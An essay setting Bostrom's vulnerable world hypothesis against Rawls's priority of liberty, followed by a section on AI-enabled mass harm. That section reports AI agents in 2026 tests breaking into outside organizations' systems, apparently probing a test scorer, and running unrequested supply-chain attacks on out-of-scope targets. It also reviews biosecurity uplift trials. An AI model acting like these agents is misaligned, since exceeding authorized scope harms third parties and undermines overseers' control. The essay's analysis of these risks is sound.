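# Preventive surveillance in a vulnerable world and the priority of liberty

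## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the priority of liberty

Preventive surveillance means watching people in order to stop a harmful act before anyone commits it. Police do this on a small scale when they follow a suspect, and governments do it when they vet the staff of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason for doing it on an unprecedented scale in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He suggested that some future technology may be so destructive that civilization will survive it only if states can watch everyone inside their borders and some authority can bind the states themselves. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that such a technology lies ahead.

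Liberal political philosophy has a principle that seems to forbid preventive surveillance, which the American philosopher John Rawls called the priority of liberty. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), he held that a just society may limit a basic liberty, such as freedom of conscience, only to protect other basic liberties, and not for the sake of wealth, efficiency or the general good. He had defended an earlier version of the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls was writing about constitutions, and above all about political speech, decades before Bostrom described the danger of a black-ball technology. Whether their positions conflict depends on the qualifications each man attached to his own.

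### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put it back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than to particularly wise technology policy.

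His main illustration alters the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb this way turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world, which he calls "easy nukes", where someone could instead make a bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

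Szilard has no good options in this scenario. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without giving a reason, many will ignore him, but if he gives the reason, he spreads the secret. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, the excluded students and professors would try to guess the danger, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would find the same result on their own. Confiscating the ingredients would also fail. A government could ban glass, but shards would remain across the landscape for years, and no society can do without metal. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. Bostrom imagines informant networks, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for anyone holding forbidden materials, and he labels this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one,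 order collapses into civil wars with nuclear weapons, and any civilization that later relearned how to make glass and electric current would make the same discovery again.

The story shows that a world can be vulnerable through no fault of its inhabitants, because nobody in 1933 had any control over how much uranium a bomb would need. But it gives no evidence about how many such dangers remain to be discovered. Bostrom accepts this and leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

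### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. It sets no date, and it does not imply that civilization is doomed, because it allows that the world might leave that condition.

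That condition is the present world order, and he gives it three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. Their surveillance and interception are not reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to act illegally, particularly in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power and comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

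Even well-run states fall short of the policing standard. They all try to prevent murder, but murders still happen. Societies can absorb that failure rate today, but it could be fatal if each murderer were able to destroy a city.

"Devastation" also has a threshold. It means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for more than a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less and had mostly recovered within a few years.

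Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" below human extinction, though he also defines a separate, existential version of the hypothesis. He chose the lower threshold to identify when the consequences of carrying on as now become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would favour a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction. His definition therefore depends on a judgement about trade-offs that a follower of Rawls need not share.

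The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* challenges the hypothesis's premises, objecting that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it is unclear why anyone must assume technological development will continue. The first objection has force if a black ball requires many willing participants, but little if it requires a few hundred, or one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which would mean upwards of 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He offers no measurement to support this, only examples. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. These cases are decent evidence that the residual exists, but poor evidence of its size.

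The hypothesis only concerns what follows if technological development continues, so doubting that it will continue does not refute the hypothesis. The doubt does matter when choosing a remedy, because a world that could stop or steer invention would need less surveillance.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by where the danger comes from.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
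|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely | "Easy nukes": a bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 |
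| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning users set off the disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

Type-1 vulnerabilities, the category that leads to mass surveillance, are defined by how easy it is to cause harm and how severe that harm is. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world would count as vulnerable. If the same five people could instead produce a germ that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilization would fall within a few years. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore exists where moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or where extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. In the easy-nukes case, hundreds of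 bombers acting without coordination end civilization, though no single bomber does so alone.

In a Type-2a world, the people who hold the weapon can have quite ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, largely because neither side could find the other's missile submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, warheads more fragile and launches hard to detect. Whoever fired first would have come through relatively unharmed, or might have believed so, and mutual fear could have led one side to strike. In a footnote he gives a possible real case, a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to a rival who will take greater risks.

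Bostrom reserves Type-0 for accidental catastrophes that well-coordinated actors would still have caused by mistake. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded that it would not. Nine years later, other nuclear scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. If the earlier calculation had been the wrong one, human history would have ended in 1945. Yet Bostrom hesitates to classify even that case as Type-0, because the Manhattan Project's leaders might have accepted a known 1 per cent risk for fear of a German bomb, which would make it a failure of coordination between rivals.

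### Four ways to stabilize the world

The definition names two conditions, continued technological development and the semi-anarchic order, which has three features. Changing the course of technological development or any one of those features might in principle stabilize a vulnerable world, so Bostrom considers restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance.

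He quickly rejects a general halt to technology. Because he counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology, a complete halt would end inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and he would consider permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom is more favourable to narrower limits. He would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes by laser, for example, because a cheaper route to weapons-grade material would weaken one of the main barriers to building a bomb, and a slight saving on nuclear power would not outweigh that harm. More generally, he favours what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the weapon or soon after it. This gains time, but it fails where the defence is much harder to develop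 than the weapon, or where attack keeps its advantage however far both sides advance.

Changing people's motives seems even less effective against a Type-1 danger. If one willing person is enough to cause devastation, shrinking the apocalyptic residual achieves nothing until it reaches zero. If the black ball requires more people, shrinking the residual helps, but surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving it might cut the Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one destroyer, a hundred or ten thousand, so he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves the world only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, along that scale. The chance of devastation therefore drops by about 10 percentage points if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and by about 5 if it spans six. This result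 depends on the assumption of even odds across the scale, which he presents as arguable.

Ordinary self-interest makes it hard to avert a Type-2b danger by changing people's motives. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt enough people. If moral education raised the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent of income, that would be a dramatic rise in altruism, but it would rescue the world only in cases where the private gain lies between those two figures. Changing motives offers more hope in Type-2a cases, where the relevant actors may be a handful of governments. Two nuclear powers that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear even if either could safely strike first.

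More specific measures have similar limits. Secrecy does not prevent rediscovery, and controls on materials fail when the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence does not stop people who accept their own destruction, and one actor's caution does not help if an incautious actor follows. Bostrom concludes that only the two remaining responses give civilization a general ability to survive black balls.

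Preventive policing, in Bostrom's sense, means that a state can monitor its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. His extreme example is a "freedom tag", a camera and microphone that everyone wears around the neck. He also considers building such a system in advance and holding it in reserve, since a discovery could leave only hours or days to react. Domestic surveillance does little about Type-2a dangers, in which states themselves are the threat, and he concedes that stronger internal control could make wars between states worse. For these problems he turns to global governance, a reliable power to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. That power would extend to states that decline to monitor their own people, if one state's refusal could expose everyone to a lethal pandemic. He writes that humanity could stabilize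 most vulnerabilities if it had both capacities. Type-0 seems to be the exception, because in a true Type-0 case coordinated and well-policed actors would still have used the destructive technology.

Bostrom's practical advice is much milder than this. He suggests that anyone trying to reduce the danger might begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, background checks for staff in some laboratories, and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers. A few closely monitored firms could synthesize DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. He warns that such steps cover only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a time. But they matter for the dispute with the liberal because they leave fewer cases in which mass surveillance is the only remaining option.

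### A reason without a verdict

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He calls this reason considerable and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether these measures would be desirable overall.

He also lists dangers of surveillance and world government. Better means of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use ubiquitous surveillance to impose its view on every part of life. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. He says little more about these dangers because he assumes readers already know them, and he warns that his brevity does not mean he thinks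 them minor.

The argument also supports new powers only for suppressing acts that a very large majority of the population very strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It doesn't support better ways of catching tax cheats or dissidents, except where building them helps with the main task. But this limit doesn't restrict whom the state may watch. To catch one plotter in a million without knowing who the plotter is, a state has to watch the other 999,999 as well. Bostrom also doesn't require the new capacities to work by fully legitimate means. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower able to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency would be enough.

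People who retell Bostrom's argument tend to omit its qualifications. When he presented the idea at a TED conference in Vancouver in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran the story under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom was more guarded when he spoke to the reporter. He said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". His claim was that a general capacity to survive black balls would require both.

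In 2023 he returned to surveillance in an interview with the magazine UnHerd. According to the commentary *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he discussed the possibility that AI could make surveillance more effective and could make a power structure permanent, including a tyranny, but he did not predict that it would. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, he had already imagined a centralized AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance.

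### Rawls's principles and the list of liberties

Rawls starts from two principles of justice, the first of which takes priority over the second. Under the first, every person has the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, so long as everyone else can enjoy a similar scheme. Under the second, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

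Rawls adopted "fully adequate" to replace the wording in *A Theory of Justice*, where he had asked for the most extensive total system of liberties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that a purely quantitative test works only in the simplest cases. Rawls came to agree, and added that the scheme of liberties is not meant to maximize anything. Nobody can therefore defend a surveillance programme on his principles simply by adding up the liberty of all the people it might save from catastrophe and finding a larger total.

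Rawls defines the basic liberties by a list: freedom of thought and liberty of conscience; the political liberties, such as voting and standing for office, and freedom of association; the liberty and integrity of the person, which slavery and the denial of free movement violate; and the rights that belong to the rule of law. He gives priority only to these liberties, not to liberty as such. Advertising a product, for example, is an important liberty in a market economy, but it is not basic, so a legislature may restrict it for ordinary economic reasons.

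Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include privacy as a separate liberty, so a person who objects to cameras or phone records on his terms has to show that the surveillance damages a liberty on the list. Such damage is not hard to identify. Bostrom himself suggests that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become guarded and conventional, and that people with unpopular beliefs may lose the refuge of anonymity. These effects would harm freedom of thought and association. Adding privacy to the list would be simpler, but Rawls cautions against lengthening it because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties and bringing back the unguided balancing that the list was meant to prevent.

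### What the priority forbids and what it allows

Rawls gives the basic liberties absolute weight against the public good and against what he calls perfectionist values, ideals of human excellence that a state might want to promote. A government may not take the vote from a group because its members would block policies that the economy needs. It may not run a discriminatory draft in wartime, even if that is the least disruptive way to raise an army. The ban applies even when the people who lose a liberty are the ones who benefit. An agreement to give up a basic liberty has no legal force, however rational and voluntary it is.

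Rawls also holds that a majority cannot vote the basic liberties away, however large and lasting it is. Bostrom predicts that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if that would forestall another attack, though he does not endorse the policy. For Rawls, that support would be no reason at all to deny anyone a basic liberty.

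Although the basic liberties have absolute weight against the public good, no single liberty is absolute, because the liberties conflict and a society has to fit them into one scheme. So Rawls distinguishes restricting a liberty from regulating it. Rules of order regulate speech in a debate, where not everyone can speak at once, while a ban on arguing for some religious or political doctrine restricts it. Regulation is consistent with the priority of liberty as long as it leaves intact the "central range of application" of each liberty, the core that citizens need to use it for its main purposes. For political speech, that core includes the freedom to criticize the government without committing a crime, a press free of prior restraint except in special cases, and the freedom to advocate even revolutionary doctrines.

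Rawls applies the distinction to limits on campaign spending, which he accepts on three conditions. The limits must not restrict the content of speech, must not place an undue burden on any political group, and must suit their purpose of giving citizens a fair chance of political influence whatever their wealth. A rule becomes unreasonable once people know of a considerably less restrictive alternative that works equally well and is available. Rawls does not require the least restrictive rule imaginable, since nobody can know what that is. He was not writing about surveillance, but the conditions apply naturally to it. A monitoring scheme that in practice falls on one religion would fail the test of undue burden, and universal monitoring would fail the test of alternatives wherever controlling a few materials worked equally well.

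Rawls also limits the priority of liberty to "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning social circumstances that allow people to establish the basic liberties effectively and exercise them fully, provided the political will exists. These conditions depend on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions, its level of economic development and other factors he doesn't name. The required level of wealth is not especially high, and Rawls took it as evident that the United States of his day met the standard. The priority still applies to a society that could maintain the liberties but lacks the will to do so.

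Rawls does not discuss whether a Type-1 vulnerability would end reasonably favorable conditions. A defender of surveillance could say that no society can fully exercise freedom of movement or association while private individuals are blowing up cities, and that seems right in the easy-nukes world. It is much less clear that the mere possibility of a black ball has the same effect when courts, elections and newspapers are all working.

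### Why liberty has this weight

Rawls's answer rests on a conception of the citizen. He attributes two moral powers to people who take part in social cooperation. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worth living. The basic liberties are the social conditions people need to develop these powers and to use them in two tasks he calls fundamental: judging whether their society's institutions are just and directing their own lives.

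Rawls gets from there to the priority rule through the original position, in which imagined representatives must choose principles for a society without knowing the wealth, talents or beliefs of the people they represent. A representative does not know whether his client belongs to the majority religion or to a small, unpopular sect. If he accepted weaker protection for minority faiths in the hope that his client is in the majority, he would be gambling with something the client may regard as non-negotiable. Rawls comments that anyone willing to take that bet does not know what a religious or moral conviction is. He also argues that citizens support each other's self-respect when they affirm one another's worth by publicly guaranteeing each other's liberties, and that this guarantee is more stable when it does not rest on speculative calculations of net social benefit.

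One could also use Rawls's device to argue for surveillance. The representatives do not know whether their clients will die in a catastrophe that surveillance would have prevented, and people who die can no longer exercise their moral powers. The objection is fair, but Rawls leaves room for an answer. He says that the parties choose the priority of liberty on the assumption that conditions are reasonably favorable, so the argument was not meant to cover a society on the edge of destruction.

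### Weighing reasons and excluding them

The two positions come closest to conflicting directly in Rawls's discussion of a rule from American free-speech law. Judge Learned Hand proposed that courts ask whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the invasion of free speech needed to avoid it. The state may act if *p* × *G* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the evil, *G* its gravity and *C* the harm to free speech. The Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Dennis v. United States* in 1951. Rawls objects that it reads like a maxim of decision theory. It treats free speech as one value among others, so even a remote danger can justify suppressing speech if the danger is large enough.

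Bostrom's reason for surveillance has the same structure. It grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable, and that probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. If a surveillance system reduced the chance of 1.2 billion deaths, the lower edge of his threshold, by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be 1.2 million lives. Bostrom does not do this calculation, and he allows that serious drawbacks could outweigh the reason for surveillance. But once reasons of this form can be weighed against a basic liberty, a bad enough catastrophe can justify restricting it.

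Rawls would replace Hand's rule with a test that allows restrictions on political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions cannot work effectively or take the steps needed to preserve themselves. An emergency is not enough, even one that threatens to destroy the state. Those in power must argue from the specific nature of the present situation that such a crisis exists, and the restriction must be the only way to preserve those institutions and other basic liberties. He thinks conditions in the United States have never met this test, and he cites the elections of 1862–64, held during the Civil War. A country with vigorous democratic traditions might never face such a crisis unless an outside force overwhelmed it.

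Bostrom and Rawls therefore also differ about timing. Bostrom wants the preventive capacity in place before anyone can see the particular danger, because by then it may be too late to build that capacity. Rawls requires a crisis that people can already identify. His test concerns the content of political speech, and applying it to cameras or data collection is an inference he did not draw himself. Some monitoring may be mere regulation, which needs no crisis. But any programme that reaches the central range of a basic liberty would have to meet a similar test, and the possibility of a future black ball would not be enough.

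The survival argument still has some force under the priority of liberty. A state may limit one basic liberty to prevent a greater loss to the basic liberties as a whole, and mass murder on Bostrom's scale would presumably count as such a loss, since it destroys the persons whose liberty and integrity those liberties protect. The economic half of his threshold, a fall of more than 50 per cent in world output for over a decade, provides a weaker justification. Such a fall would be a calamity, but by itself it concerns the public good, which Rawls gives no weight against the basic liberties. It could count only indirectly, through its effects on free institutions.

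Rawls knew that some people would reject the exclusion outright. He thought he had reached an impasse with anyone who holds that it is always rational to give up a little of one human interest for enough of another. To continue the discussion, he proposed to show that the basic liberties belong to a coherent and workable conception of justice for a democratic society. A technology that let anyone destroy a city would be a reason to question whether that conception is workable.

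## Whether AI puts mass destruction within reach of small groups

The case for watching everyone depends on there being a technology that lets a few people devastate civilization. Bostrom did not claim in 2019 that such a technology existed. AI is now an obvious candidate, because a model that can explain laboratory work or find flaws in software lets people do work that once took years to learn. But people use "AI risk" for several dangers, and watching private citizens would help with only some of them.

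### Sorting the dangers

A would-be bioterrorist with no training could ask a chatbot for help in the laboratory. A lone hacker could direct an AI agent, a model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself, to attack hospitals or power grids. Both dangers are Type-1 if the harm could devastate civilization, but that condition is demanding. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be an atrocity, yet the death toll in Bostrom's threshold is about 120,000 times as high.

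The race to build superintelligence, by contrast, is Bostrom's example of a Type-2a danger. He also lists AI and swarms of killer drones among the advances that could give states a new "safe first strike". He adds in a footnote that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

The classification matters because surveillance of citizens is a remedy for Type-1 dangers, but Bostrom thinks it could worsen rivalry between states. He observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic policing would increase Type-2a dangers on balance, unless states also had a reliable way to settle their disputes. Bostrom's argument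 therefore gives someone who mainly fears an arms race between states little reason to support cameras on every citizen, and some reason to oppose them.

AI agents that act without authorization fit his typology badly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

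No member of the apocalyptic residual ordered these attacks. Bostrom's nearest category is Type-0, which he describes as the limiting case of Type-1. In it, responsible people can cause a disaster without ill intent by going ahead after ordinary scrutiny. But if a developer cuts that scrutiny short because a competitor is close behind, the same accident belongs under Type-2a.

A scheme from the AI safety organization Apollo Research describes such events better. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control over AI by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The July incidents look like deviations. Stix and colleagues expect society to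 eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. As precautions, they propose limits on where a system runs, what it can reach and what its operators authorize it to do, all of which a state can impose without watching private citizens.

There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought the materials or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. An agent could still help a person who wants to do these things, which would again be a Type-1 danger. The surveillance argument depends on how much AI helps such a person.

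### A trial in a working laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

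The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, so such blocking cannot explain the results. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

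| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure. The AI group's advantage in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those with good attendance (P = 0.025). AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to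 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the mid-2025 models probably had no large effect, but that a precise estimate would take a larger sample. That conclusion is fair, since a modest effect remains quite possible.

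*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and from RAND, found that many novices failed at the DNA task because they used the wrong fragments or the wrong method. Many people had blamed the novices' failures on a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice at the bench. If that were the only cause, better chatbots would change little. Hong's team had counted 56 AI users as having requested the correct fragments. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to make the correct DNA, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. But many had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those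 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. This is plausible but untested, and they accept that people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the lab work anyway.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task Hong's team had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

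Five novices in the internet group completed the core tasks without AI. If those skills were enough to start a pandemic, the world would already be in grave danger, and AI would only add to it. The remaining obstacles must lie in what the trial supplied or left out. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore measures AI's effect on one part of the path to a weapon. A state can guard other parts, such as the supply of materials, without putting people under surveillance.

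### Trained users and stronger models

AI makes a clearer difference on tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks. The newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy was 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so most answers were still wrong. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a different calculation. Earlier experiments with weaker models found smaller effects, if any. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and saw at most a mild, non-significant improvement, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

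The best models can now do some of this work without a human partner. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and leading agents match or exceed human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote a protocol and ran it on a liquid-handling robot, which successfully assembled DNA. Such automation could remove part of the barrier that stopped the novices in Cambridge, although a robot belongs to a laboratory whose owners can supervise its use.

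Trained people may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Such actors are dangerous, but Type-1 vulnerabilities concern people with few resources.

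Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, makes a similar point in a Guardian article that the Romanian outlet Digi24 relayed as *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. She says that when established organizations use AI, it amplifies expertise they already have. The article also describes five cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. In one, they were apparently planning mutations that would help a highly pathogenic bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a person's intentions can't be judged from the request alone. In a case from India, police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn how to make the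 poison ricin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

If trained people in working laboratories account for most of the added danger, a state has a much smaller group to watch. Bostrom writes that a black-ball technology may at first be so difficult that only specialists in particular laboratories can use it, and that screening them more closely could substantially reduce the risk for several years. He thinks this would give society time to prepare for when the technology becomes easy to use.

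### Hacking and open models

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated computer networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Supply-chain attacks corrupt software that other organizations then install, so one successful attack can spread widely. The large increase between the two models concerns both skill and unauthorized behaviour.

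Neither figure measures how much damage a real attack would do. Bostrom notes that hackers already attack cities' services for money, ideology or curiosity, and that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. Despite its many willing attackers, hacking has not come near his threshold of devastation. A new pathogen, by contrast, could conceivably kill billions, but very few people would want to release one.

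Developers can filter requests and close accounts only while they control the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters the developer has published, and run it where the developer can't monitor its use. These models trail the best closed ones. On the general capability index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led in September 2026 with 58 points. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports a score of 46.3 for Xiaomi's leading open model, based on Xiaomi's own figures. A gap on a general index is a poor guide to the gap in biology, and it only delays the risk, since open models keep improving.

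The AI developer Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave a novice more help than the open-weight model Kimi K3 did in planning the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was small and included no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. If each developer asks only whether its model adds much to what the public already has, the help available to everyone can still rise a long way in small steps.

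Specialized models may shorten the delay. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models designed complete genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that killed bacteria. Such models can be relatively lightweight and still do advanced design work if trained on good biological data. A lag among large general models would then be weak evidence about which biological tools a small group could run.

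The evidence up to November 2026 supports the claim that capabilities are growing in biology and, even more, in hacking. It does not demonstrate a Type-1 vulnerability, because nobody has shown that a small group with AI's help could make and release a weapon that kills on Bostrom's scale. This is limited reassurance, because no ethical experiment could test the whole process, and the one large laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old.

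### Willing attackers and working defences

A sceptic can accept that AI spreads dangerous skills but deny that catastrophe will follow, because so few people want to cause one. Terrorists with political aims usually want something from the survivors, which gives governments a chance to bargain. Groups that want destruction for its own sake may be too small and isolated to be competent.

Bostrom's answer is his case of the five-person team with a lethal germ, where one success anywhere is enough to cause mass destruction. He also expects more attempts after a first attack shows that it can be done. If *n* groups try independently, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 attempts and a 1 per cent chance for each, that is 63 per cent.

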